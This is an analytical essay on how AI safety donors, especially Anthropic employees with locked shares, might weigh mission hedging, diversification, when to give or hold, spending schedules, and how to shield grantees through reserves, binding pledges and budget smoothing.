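Dickens (2022), *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, is the most detailed attempt to quantify this for AI. Dickens asked whether a donor's next dollar should go into AI shares or a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. In the main version of the model, the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress.

The case for holding AI shares depends mostly on how much AI progress varies and how closely share prices follow it. Dickens used industry revenue, benchmark scores and forecasts to estimate the yearly volatility of AI progress at 4% to 20%. Between 2008 and 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with benchmark scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The S&P 500's correlation was 0.15, so chip shares were hardly a better hedge than the US market as a whole.

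If AI progress had a volatility of 15%, a mission hedge would need a correlation with it of about 0.3 to beat a global mix of shares and bonds. At 10% volatility, it would need about 0.5, which Dickens considered close to the highest achievable. Dickens thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into a mission hedge. Donors who can't borrow to invest are an exception, because the diversified portfolio loses much of its advantage without leverage.

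The data are old. In 2022, AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google, and few listed companies worked only on AI. Anthropic's shares may follow AI progress more closely than chip shares did.

Dickens's figures still give a sense of scale. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and that amount grows in proportion to AI progress, then the hedge justifies adding this much of the share to a portfolio:

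**extra fraction = correlation × volatility of AI progress ÷ volatility of the share**

If AI progress has a volatility of 14%, a group of AI shares has a volatility of 25%, and the correlation between them is 0.3, the extra fraction is about 17%. For a single share with 70% volatility, like the one in the lockup example, it is 6%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 and the volatility of AI progress to 20% would increase the fraction for the single share to only 14%.

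Many Anthropic employees probably already have far more than that in the company. Dickens asked whether donors should buy AI shares, while these donors are deciding how many to keep. Mission hedging gives them a reason to keep some, but not to leave nearly everything in one company.

Dickens treats underpricing as a separate question, and the case for holding AI shares on those grounds can be much easier to make. Under assumptions fairly unfavourable to hedging, AI shares would need to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global mix, but by ten to look better than the more specialised portfolio that Dickens prefers.

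### Should small donors take more risk?

A donor who supplies a tiny part of a cause's money can take more risk than one who supplies most of it. Suppose a cause has $1 billion, and each doubling of its money adds the same amount of good. If a donor who holds $1 million of that bets it all on a fair coin toss, double or nothing, the risk is as bad for the cause as losing about $500 for certain. If a donor who holds $900 million bets it all the same way, the risk is as bad as losing about $564 million for certain.

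This assumes that the other $999 million does not shrink when the small donor loses the bet. That assumption fails when many donors hold the same stock.

Suppose instead that 900 donors each hold $1 million of the same share, and the cause has another $100 million in cash. The share will either double or become worthless, with equal probability. If everyone holds, the cause ends up with either $1.9 billion or $100 million. An extra dollar does 19 times as much good in the poor outcome as in the rich one.

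Suppose one of the 900 donors considers selling. If they hold, they will have $2 million to give when the cause is already well funded and nothing when it is short of money. If they sell, they will have $1 million in either case, which does about ten times as much good on average. For holding to do as well, the need for safety work would have to be 19 times greater when the share doubles than when it becomes worthless. So a donor with about 0.1% of the money should be almost as cautious as one who controls all 900 holdings.

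Actual safety funding isn't that concentrated, but much of the expected money depends on a few companies. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion, a figure that depends on the valuations of two companies.

Carol N made a related objection to Forethought in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Imagine a donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders may soon give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of the total.

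The donor's part of the funding falls from half to 1% because other people's money becomes available, which would happen even if share prices stayed flat. But the objection is right that a rise in AI shares won't increase a donor's part if everyone else owns them too.

The small-donor argument still works for a donor whose risks differ from other donors'. A safety donor with shares in a young biotech company could reasonably hold them for the expected return. An Anthropic employee who supports a cause that few colleagues fund could reasonably do the same with their Anthropic shares.

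### Why not a basket of AI shares?

A donor who wants more money if AI advances quickly doesn't need to bet only on Anthropic. A rival could build the most powerful models, and Anthropic's shares could fall just as safety work became more urgent. In September, after OpenAI released its Astra model, shares in the computing company CoreWeave rose 15% while Nvidia's fell 2%, according to Roytburg. When a reader raised the risk of a scandal at an AI company in the comments on *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, Hillebrandt replied that donors should diversify within the hedge.

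Suppose Anthropic's shares have 70% volatility. News that moves all AI companies equally would alone produce 30% volatility. The rest of the movement is specific to Anthropic and unrelated to how much money safety work needs. A basket of ten similar companies keeps all of the shared movement, but most of the company-specific movement cancels out, so the basket's volatility is about 36%.

A dollar in the basket then hedges as well as a dollar in Anthropic, with about half the volatility. The median result after five years would be 72% of the mean for the basket and 29% for the single share, by the formula for median returns in the case for selling early. Real AI companies also share suppliers and customers, so the benefit of diversifying would be somewhat smaller.

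Roth Tran's model is consistent with this, because it supports taking company-specific risk only where that risk moves with the harm the foundation is fighting. Changes in Anthropic's own value would have to track the danger from AI better than changes in the whole industry's value do, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

If a donor-advised fund offers a basket, an employee can avoid the tax on switching by donating the shares first and asking the fund to exchange them for the basket once the lockup ends.

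The basket should probably contain less Anthropic than an ordinary AI index does. Other safety donors already hold a lot of it, and they will have less to give if a competitor overtakes the company. In that case, shares in the competitor would be more useful to the field than additional Anthropic shares.

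## The case for spending now

AI safety donors may have only a few years in which their money can make much difference. If the decisive developments in AI come in 2029, money from shares sold in 2031 will come too late to help, even if the shares have tripled in value. Many other donors are about to start giving, so a dollar given to a safety group this winter may do more good than a dollar given next year, when those donors are giving too.

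### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, made the argument about other donors in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give Kaufman's favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives half in each year, the second $100,000 adds 1% to next year's budget. If he gives everything now, that $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget. The early money also helps the charity hire and train people, so it can use the $10 million well.

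Kaufman already regretted missing a similar chance to give more to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Readers who replied to Kaufman disagreed widely about how much money was coming. One set of guesses came to $7.5 billion over 20 years. Another reader thought that was far too high and expected $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years. A third expected much more than $1 billion, citing the company's match and the founders' pledges. The third estimate looks right so far, given the roughly $70 billion of pledged and matched shares, though grantees have not yet received most of that money.

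The replies about timing have proved more accurate. Some readers expected busy employees to put off their decisions, or to keep money they had meant to give away. Kaufman himself warned that the listing could take a long time. When he wrote, the median listing date on the prediction market Manifold was June 2027, and Anthropic listed about seven months earlier than that. In an interview quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill now expects the money to arrive "in a staggered way over the next year".

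The argument is weaker for causes that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support. A group campaigning for a halt to AI development may have no more money in 2028 than it has today, so its donors have less reason to give now.

By May 2026 Kaufman was also worried about time running out. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he explained that he and his wife had drawn on their savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income. If AI goes very badly, he reasoned, long-term savings will be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, the family won't need them. Savings matter mainly if the world stays fairly normal, which he thought was becoming less likely. (Their net worth still rose 18% that year after inflation, because their retirement savings did well.)

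### When holding beats giving

A simple rule combines both arguments with the possible gain from keeping the shares. Holding for another year beats giving now if:

**r > d + h**

Here r is the expected growth of the shares over the year, d is the fall in what a dollar achieves (for example, because other donors have already funded the best projects), and h is the chance that the money comes too late to matter.

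Suppose r is 15%, d is 10% and h is 15%. The donor should give now, because growth of 15% is less than the 25% they lose by waiting. If r is 50% instead, they should hold the shares.

The rule is a shortcut for multiplying three numbers:

**value of waiting = (1 + r) × (1 − d) × (1 − h)**

A dollar held for a year does as much good as 88 cents given today in the first case (1.15 × 0.90 × 0.85) and $1.15 in the second. The exact break-even growth rate is 31%, while the shortcut gives 25%, so the shortcut slightly understates the growth needed to justify holding when the numbers are large.

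Kaufman's example implies a d far higher than 10%. If each doubling of a charity's budget adds the same amount of good, a dollar does a tenth as much good after the budget grows tenfold. When that growth happens in one year, d is 90% for that year, and the shares would have to rise tenfold in value over the same year to compensate. A d of 10% corresponds to a budget that grows by about 11% a year.

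AI safety will probably fall between those two, at least for a while. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic money could add $37 billion a year to giving across all causes, or about $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors spent faster. Even a small part of that could double the safety field's budget. If it did so within a year, d would be 50%, and the shares would have to double before waiting paid off, even with no risk of being too late. But that drop happens only once, so a donor who has already missed it has less reason to hurry.

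The growth rate is just as uncertain. A tenfold return, the low end of what Forethought expects from AI shares, works out to 78% a year over four years or 26% a year over ten. With d at 10% and h at 15%, a tenfold return justifies waiting only if it comes within about eight and a half years.

The timing of the growth also matters. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI takes off this year, in which case the shares quadruple but the money comes too late to be useful. Otherwise the shares rise by 6%. The expected growth is still 50%, so under the rule the donor should hold. But the donor can use the money only if AI doesn't take off, and holding a dollar of shares for a year is worth only as much as giving 81 cents today. A donor should therefore calculate r only from futures in which they could still spend the money well.

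Mission hedging relies on the opposite assumption, that money does the most good when AI advances quickly. It is inconsistent for a donor to hold AI shares because fast progress makes money more useful and also to give everything now because fast progress makes money useless, unless "fast" means something different in each case. For example, money could be very useful while AI is speeding up and worthless a year later, but then the donor has to sell the shares and grant the proceeds within that year.

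### What AI forecasts imply for h

AI timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human experts across most work. Forecasters usually give the chance of an event by some date, which a donor can convert into a yearly chance. If the chance is P over n years and stays the same each year, then:

**h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)**

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely a runaway improvement in AI software is, in which AI systems make AI research much faster without needing more chips. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

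Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two stages. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In late November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, that gap would put full AGI four to seven years from now.

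The table uses a d of 10% and takes each forecast event as the point when money comes too late. For Legg, it uses a range of four to seven years for the median date.

| Forecast | Yearly chance h | Growth needed to justify holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, runaway software progress | 3–7% | 15–20% |
| Legg, full AGI | 9–16% | 23–32% |
| Kokotajlo, runaway software progress | at least 21% | at least 40% |
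| Christiano, AI that could overthrow the government | 33% | 67% |

A donor who agrees with Erdil could reasonably hold shares they expect to grow by 25% a year, but one who agrees with Kokotajlo should give now instead.

None of these events is the same as "too late", and the choice of event can matter more than the choice of forecaster. If money became useless at minimal AGI, Legg's 65% would imply an h of about 60%, and the shares would have to nearly triple in a year. That cut-off seems much too early, because safety groups could still do plenty with AI that matches an ordinary person. But some grants have to be made well before the deadline. If the deadline is the end of 2030 and it takes two years to train a researcher, a donor has to fund the training by the end of 2028.

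Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress. This is a reason to raise h, but not by much, because the forecasts concerned what AI can do, not when philanthropy stops working.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The rule compares giving now with waiting one more year. A large funder also needs to know how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to work this out in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

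In their model, one funder controls all the money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows. Research and influence both make the world better prepared for AGI. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. A program searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success.

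The user can set about 40 inputs. Cook's own guesses start with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. Under these guesses, doubling a year's research spending speeds up research by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence adds only 15%. Influence also loses half its value in just under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

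The table gives the recommended spending as a yearly percentage of the funder's money, averaged over 2022 to 2030. All the figures are approximate.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought funders were then spending at most 3% a year on AI risk. In the medium case, with AGI around 2030, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms compared with spending 4% a year forever, so a 20% chance would become about 28%. In the hard case, with AGI around 2050, the gain was less than 2%.

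In the bottom row, where the problem is hard, the funder should spend very quickly if AGI is close but slowly if it is decades away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A modest effort today hardly improves the odds on a hard problem, so a funder with plenty of time does better to save until they can afford an effort that reaches the steep part of the curve.

The recommended rate rises if the risk from other catastrophes is higher or if large budgets are easier to spend well. In this model, the rate falls if money grows more slowly, because a funder who expects to have less money later has to make today's money last. Under the simple rule, low growth is instead a reason to give now.

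In another test, starting with 50% less money cut the chance of success by 31%, while starting with 50% more raised it by only 22%. Holding volatile shares that are equally likely to rise or fall by 50% would therefore lower the chance of success by about 5% on average, compared with holding money that kept its value. Even ten times as much money only doubled the chance of success.

The 35% is a rough estimate, because Cook had thought about some of the inputs for only five minutes. When Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. That is still more than funders were spending in 2022.

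The model also includes an optional "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend some of the remaining money. The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in how it worked. Cook called the implementation "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results. The main results exclude the alarm, but the later run with uncertain inputs includes it.

A bigger problem for today's donors is that the money in the model grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. The model can't represent thousands of Anthropic employees bringing in new money, which is central to Kaufman's argument. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new funders in early experiments and doubted that this would change much. Their estimate of the money available was also soon badly out of date, because more than half of the $32.3 billion they counted across all causes belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried,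 whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

In a separate model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors get some value from money left over after AGI, but faster spending is still better when timelines are shorter. Misjudging timelines in either direction can make a spending plan less effective. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found that a funder who was nearly sure of medium timelines gained 40% by switching to a plan for short ones after learning that AGI was close, while the opposite correction gained 20%.

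Some large funders have already sped up their spending. Cari Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which their fortune would eventually run out. The OpenAI Foundation's recent commitments are about 0.6% of its assets, far below every rate in the table. The foundation's many goals besides AI safety probably don't explain the whole gap.

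### The case for patience

Trammell is also the best-known advocate of waiting. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed him about investing money for future generations to give away. Most people would rather have money now than later, so they pay interest to borrow it. A donor who cares equally about people at every date can collect that interest and eventually help more people. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $131 million in a century. Later donors will also know more about what works.

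Trammell's argument depends on h, the yearly chance of being too late, being small. If h is 1%, money saved today has a 90% chance of still being useful in ten years. If h is 15%, the chance is only 20%. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* summed up Trammell's view as doubting that we live at the most important time in history. Someone who thinks AI makes the next few years unusually important can accept all his reasoning about interest and still give now.

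*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges this limit too, noting that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Patience also doesn't justify holding AI shares in particular, since an index fund could provide the returns that Trammell's argument relies on.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that recipients could invest the money themselves. A donor could give a safety group three years of funding today, and the group could keep two years' worth in reserve. It could then spend faster in an emergency without waiting for the donor to decide.

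MacAskill argues for a much shorter wait than Trammell does. He and Tom Davidson of Forethought think donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Safety groups now struggle to hire good people quickly. If AI could do a researcher's work, a donor could buy the work of thousands of researchers in a week, for example on defences against engineered diseases. In the rule, d would then be negative, because each dollar would achieve more than it does today.

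In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor should give perhaps 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would give 30% to 50%, or roughly 9% to 15% of today's budget a year instead of 1.5%. Carol N argues that new organisations need years to find out what works and earn people's trust, and that donors also need practice at giving away large sums. Some opportunities are also time-limited, such as the 2028 US election.

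In a harsher passage quoted in the comments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that once an intelligence explosion is under way, either humanity has already lost or "funding will be abundant" and the best chances to make a difference have gone. Carol N replied that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others. On that view, there would still be a lot worth funding after the danger of extinction has passed.

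Carol N is probably closer to right than MacAskill when it comes to AI safety. MacAskill's plan requires donors to notice that the explosion has started, sell their shares and make good grants within months, while everyone else is trying to do the same. Forethought itself raises the worry that learning to give well at scale takes time that AI labour can't shorten. It also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. For a few billionaires, it makes sense to keep some money back in case they have misjudged the timing.

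### What a donor with locked shares can do

Most Anthropic employees can't give their shares away yet, however urgent they think the problem is, but they may have other money to give. Kaufman gave from ordinary savings, and an employee could give part of their salary or cash from shares they sold in November.

Cash should normally supplement matched shares rather than replace them. With d at 10% and h at 15%, waiting four months reduces the good a gift would do by about 9%, far less than losing Anthropic's match would.

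A donor could also borrow. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate* raised this option long before the Anthropic listing. Suppose an employee borrows $100,000 for six months at 9% a year and gives it to a safety group at once. They will owe $104,500. On the same assumptions, a gift made six months later would have to be about $114,000 to do as much good, so the loan is worth its cost. But the employee still owes the money if the shares crash. Lockup agreements usually bar holders from using locked shares as security, so the lender would have to rely on the employee's salary or other assets. The employee also can't repay the loan from a donor-advised fund, because US rules bar these accounts from benefiting the donor.

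A swap with an outside donor, like the one Manifund proposed, would produce cash immediately if the lockup allowed it.

The cheapest option is a dated commitment. An employee could tell a safety group in December that they intend to recommend a $200,000 grant by 30 June 2027. Hiring a researcher can easily take four months, so the group could advertise the job now and sign the contract once the money arrives. Another funder might cover the first few months. The donor should promise much less than the shares are worth today because, on the assumptions in the earlier lockup example, there is about a 12% chance that they lose more than half their value in six months. If the money will come from a donor-advised fund, the promise should be a statement of intent, because using the fund to pay a donor's binding personal pledge can cause tax problems.

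### Selling now and granting later

Selling shares and making grants are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. A donor who thinks Anthropic is too risky can sell now and choose a grantee later, and a donor who wants to fund something urgently can keep their shares if they have other cash to give.

| | Grant now | Grant later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sell the shares** | Money matters most in the next few years | Better grants will appear, but one company's stock is too risky a place to wait |
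| **Keep the shares** | The donor has other cash and expects the shares to rise | The donor expects both high growth and better grants |

A donor who sells the shares and then waits gives up the chance of high growth, so they need a good reason to delay. If the money earns 4% in Treasury bills, d is 10% and h is 15%, a dollar held for a year does only as much good as 80 cents given today.

A short delay loses much less. An employee who sells in March and spends four months comparing safety groups loses about 7% on those figures. The research makes up for that loss if it improves their grants by at least 8%, which seems quite likely for someone who has never given away a large sum. Busy donors could also delegate the decision, as MacAskill and Mia Taylor recommend for the wealthy in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). Either way, the employee should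 tell someone which month they plan to finish.

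## The case for protecting grantees from donors' losses

If Anthropic's shares fell by half, a donor holding $50 million of them would still have $25 million. A safety group that expected $2 million a year from that donor might have to lay off half its staff. Someone has to bear the risk of a fall, and a rich funder can usually survive the loss better than a small organisation with salaries and a lease to pay.

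Suppose the group employs ten researchers at $200,000 each, including overheads. A steady $2 million a year pays for 20 researcher-years of work over two years. If the grant instead follows the share price, and pays $1 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, the group lays off five people and then hires ten, who start on average halfway through the second year. The donor has given the same $4 million, but the group has done only 15 researcher-years of work and has $1 million left over. That money can still pay for research later, but a donor who thinks AI's decisive years are close would rather have the research sooner. The example also leaves out severance pay and the loss of what the five departing researchers knew about the work.

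The argument suits a foundation with billions of dollars, which can absorb a bad year, better than it suits an engineer whose salary, savings and unvested stock all depend on Anthropic. The engineer might not be able to absorb the loss, and shouldn't promise three years of funding from shares they haven't sold.

### Cash up front and cash set aside

The simplest protection is to pay the whole grant at the start. A group that receives $6 million for three years can put it in Treasury bills and ignore the share price. The funder has to sell the shares now, so it misses any later gain, and it can't easily stop paying if the project goes badly. (Even money in the group's account may be open to a clawback, a legal demand to return what a donor paid out before going bankrupt.)

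A multi-year grant fixed in dollars but paid annually gives the funder more control and protects the grantee as long as the funder can still pay. Large funders make such commitments. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion, as Pollard reported.

Suppose a funder with $100 million of AI shares promises grantees $10 million a year for three years, starting now. If the shares fall 80% before the first payment, the funder has $20 million to cover $30 million of promises. It could avoid this by selling about $28.9 million of shares today, which at 4% interest is enough to make all three payments. The other $71 million can stay in shares without putting the grants at risk. If the shares double instead, the funder misses a gain of nearly $29 million, less a little interest.

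It also matters who holds the cash. If the donor keeps it in their own account, they can spend it on something else, and creditors can claim it if the donor goes bankrupt. A donor who moves it to a donor-advised fund can't take it back, but can still recommend a different grantee. In escrow, an independent agent holds the money and pays the group on agreed dates or when the group meets agreed conditions. Escrow protects the group if the donor loses interest and, on the right terms, if the donor goes bankrupt. The two sides have to pay lawyers to set it up, and they may later disagree about whether the group has met a condition. A donor who could get the money back usually can't take a tax deduction for it until the agent releases it.

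Anthropic has made a commitment outside AI safety that has some of these features, including a stated dollar total and end date. In November it pledged $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits, according to Canelakes. The first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes.

### Reserves, exit grants and emergency funds

Grantees can also protect themselves. A group that spends $2 million a year and holds six months of spending, or $1 million, in reserve can carry on at full size for a year if its income halves. But a group that saves 10% of its budget each year needs five years to build that reserve, so funders who want grantees to have one should probably pay for it. The group should keep the reserve in cash or Treasury bills, because donated AI shares would be worth least just when it needed them. Some donors,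 however, may see the reserve and decide that the group doesn't need their money.

An exit grant is a funder's final payment to a group it has decided to drop. $1 million would keep the same group at full size for six months, or longer if it shrinks, while it looks for other funders and gives staff proper notice. The drawback is that the funder spends money on work it no longer wants to support. In a crash, the funder may need to make many exit grants at once, so it should set aside cash for these as well.

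A group could also decide that no funder may supply more than, say, 40% of its budget, so that it keeps at least 60% if its largest funder leaves. But finding several funders takes a lot of senior staff's time, and a new group with only one willing funder would have to stay small or turn money down. The limit also works badly if the funders are three Anthropic employees, who should count as one funder.

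US tax rules already discourage dependence on one donor. Many charities must show broad public support, and one donor's gifts normally count towards this only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts through a donor-advised fund ordinarily count in full. In *Notice 2017-73* (2017), the IRS considered treating these gifts as coming from the individual donor, which would be a problem for a safety group that gets most of its money from one person's donor-advised fund.

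Funders can also share an emergency fund. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of losing their main funder in a given year and would each need $1 million to get through it. Separate reserves would tie up $10 million. If the losses are independent, a shared fund of $3 million would be enough in nearly 99 years out of 100. But a crash in AI shares could hit all ten groups in the same year, and the fund would run out after helping three. Funders should therefore make the fund larger than they would if losses were independent, and pay into it in cash before any group needs it. They also have to agree who decides which groups get help, and those decisions have to be quick because a group may have only two months of cash left.

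### When a pledge is legally binding

A grantee that has only a donor's promise may be unable to enforce it. In California, a pledge binds the donor only if they received something in return or the charity relied on the pledge to its detriment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). For example, the donor might have received naming rights to a fellowship, or a safety group might be able to prove that it signed a lease because of the pledge.

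Drennan (2015), in *Charitable Pledges*, found that US courts almost always enforce pledges to charities, even when the charity gave nothing in return and hardly relied on the money. About 95% of the standard pledge forms Drennan studied didn't clearly state whether the pledge was binding, so many donors may have taken on a debt without knowing it.

The legal reasoning can be strained. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) describes a 1936 Illinois case in which the court found that a charity had relied on a pledge simply by continuing to operate, since it could have cut its spending if it had known the donor wouldn't pay. By that standard, nearly any working charity could enforce a pledge.

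Other courts want more evidence. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, says a charity needn't prove it relied on a pledge to enforce it. Abely found that only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have adopted that rule without qualification. In New York, one charity lost its claim to a dead donor's building pledge because it hadn't started construction, hired an architect or taken on any obligations for the project.

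A safety group that plans to hire staff relying on a pledge should ask for a signed document with the amount and the payment dates. In it, the donor should state that they intend to be bound and that they know the group will hire because of the pledge. The group can then keep records of what it spends because of the pledge.

Even an enforceable pledge mainly protects a grantee from a donor who changes their mind, and does much less if the donor can't pay. In 2016, Duke University claimed the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge from the estate of Aubrey McClendon, a natural gas executive, then withdrew the claim. A small safety group would probably be even more reluctant to sue, particularly if it hoped for money from the donor's friends. Drennan points out that its directors might have a legal duty to sue anyway.

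### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Canelakes reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. This wording makes it very hard for any charity to enforce the pledges, because courts look for a promise, and Abely notes that a "mere statement of intent" isn't enough. The founders also haven't said which charities will get the money, so no group has an obvious claim. If a safety group hired ten people because of the pledges, it would struggle to argue that its reliance was reasonable when Anthropic had said publicly that the founders could withdraw them.

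The founders may still keep their word. The Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, is also, by its own description, "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract." The founders have repeated their promise in public, and Dario Amodei has already put some shares into donor-advised funds, though these amount to only about 2% of what the average founder has promised.

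A founder could commit much more without losing influence over Anthropic. Sataua explains that each founder keeps a say in the group's controlling vote as long as they hold 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. They could put nearly all the rest of their shares into donor-advised funds once the lockup allows. They could also keep the general pledge revocable and sign a binding one with a particular organization, for an amount they can pay in cash. Until a founder makes a commitment like these, grantees should leave the $112 billion out of their budgets.

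### Paying a pledge from a donor-advised fund

Donors who make a binding pledge have to be careful about which account they pay it from. US law taxes donors who recommend a grant from a donor-advised fund and get more than an incidental benefit from the grant. Using the fund to pay a debt that the donor personally owes could look like such a benefit.

The IRS addressed this in the 2017 notice. It lets the fund make a grant to a charity to which the donor has made a pledge, on three conditions:

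- The charity that runs the fund doesn't mention the pledge when it makes the grant.
- The donor gets no other benefit that is more than incidental.
- The donor doesn't try to deduct the grant from their taxes.

The rule applies to both binding and non-binding pledges, because officials accepted that the charity running the fund would find it hard to tell them apart. The grantee can then treat the pledge as paid. So a binding pledge need not cause a tax problem, though a statement of intent is still simpler.

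Private foundations don't get this exception. If a foundation pays a legally binding pledge that its founder made personally, the payment normally counts as self-dealing, which the tax code prohibits. A founder who plans to give through a foundation should have the foundation itself make the pledge.

Donors can rely on the 2017 rule until the government issues new guidance, which doesn't look imminent. In May, the Council on Foundations (2026) was still asking for proposed regulations under the relevant section of the tax code. In September, the Treasury and the IRS published a list of 121 priority projects for the coming year. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) reproduces a selection of these projects, which includes other guidance on donor-advised funds but nothing under that section.

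Some charities that run these funds have refused to pay any pledges, so a donor should check before signing one. The pledge binds only the donor, who may have to find the money elsewhere if the fund refuses.

### Cutting budgets gradually

A funder that can't guarantee every grant can still promise not to cut its whole budget at once. One way is a smoothing rule:

**next year's budget = 80% of this year's budget + 20% × 5% × assets**

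Suppose a foundation has $1 billion of AI shares and a grant budget of $50 million, and the shares then fall to $400 million. If the foundation spent 5% of its assets each year, next year's budget would drop to $20 million. Under the smoothing rule, it drops to $44 million (80% of the previous $50 million budget, plus 20% of that $20 million). If the shares stay at $400 million, the budget falls to about $39 million the year after. Grantees still lose money, but they have several years to adjust.

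Protecting grantees this way uses up the foundation's assets faster. The table assumes that the shares neither recover nor fall further, and that the foundation funds all its grants by selling shares. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year after the fall | Smoothed budget | Assets left | Budget at 5% of assets | Assets left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44 | 356 | 20 | 380 |
| 2 | 39 | 317 | 19 | 361 |
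| 3 | 34 | 283 | 18 | 343 |
| 4 | 30 | 253 | 17 | 326 |
| 5 | 27 | 226 | 16 | 310 |

Over five years, grantees get $174 million instead of about $90 million, and the foundation ends up with 27% less. In the first year it spends 11% of what it has left. Meketa (2012), an investment consultancy, warns that spending a larger part of a fund after a loss can make recovery harder. Many institutions that base spending on the previous year's amount therefore set upper and lower limits tied to the fund's market value.

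The rule resembles one that economists at Yale developed for the university's endowment. In 1999, Yale's rule gave a 70% weight to the previous year's spending, adjusted for inflation, and 30% to a 5% target, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Yale endowment tops 7 bil after decade of strong growth*. The weight on past spending was later 80%, according to Yale Daily News, whose article *Yale’s endowment, explained* puts the target at 5.25%.

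Smoothing also delays increases. Yale University earned 11.1% on its endowment in the year to June 2025, but the gain only began to reach its operating budget in July 2026. If the foundation's shares tripled to $3,000 million instead of falling, grantees would receive $70 million the next year under the rule, less than half of what 5% of the assets would provide. A donor who expects the next few years to matter most would probably find this far too slow.

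Yale is also in a much safer position than a foundation that holds one company's shares. In 2015 its endowment provided only 32% of its revenue, so even a severe fall in the endowment's value would have left most of Yale's income intact. Many safety groups have no tuition or hospital income to rely on.

A foundation that plans to spend its money quickly can run out under this rule. Suppose it aims to spend 20% of its assets a year instead of 5%, so its budget before the fall is $200 million. After the same fall to $400 million, the rule sets budgets of $176 million, $150 million and $123 million for the next three years, but by the third year the foundation has only $74 million left. A foundation that spends this quickly needs to put less weight on last year's budget or sell more of its shares before a fall.

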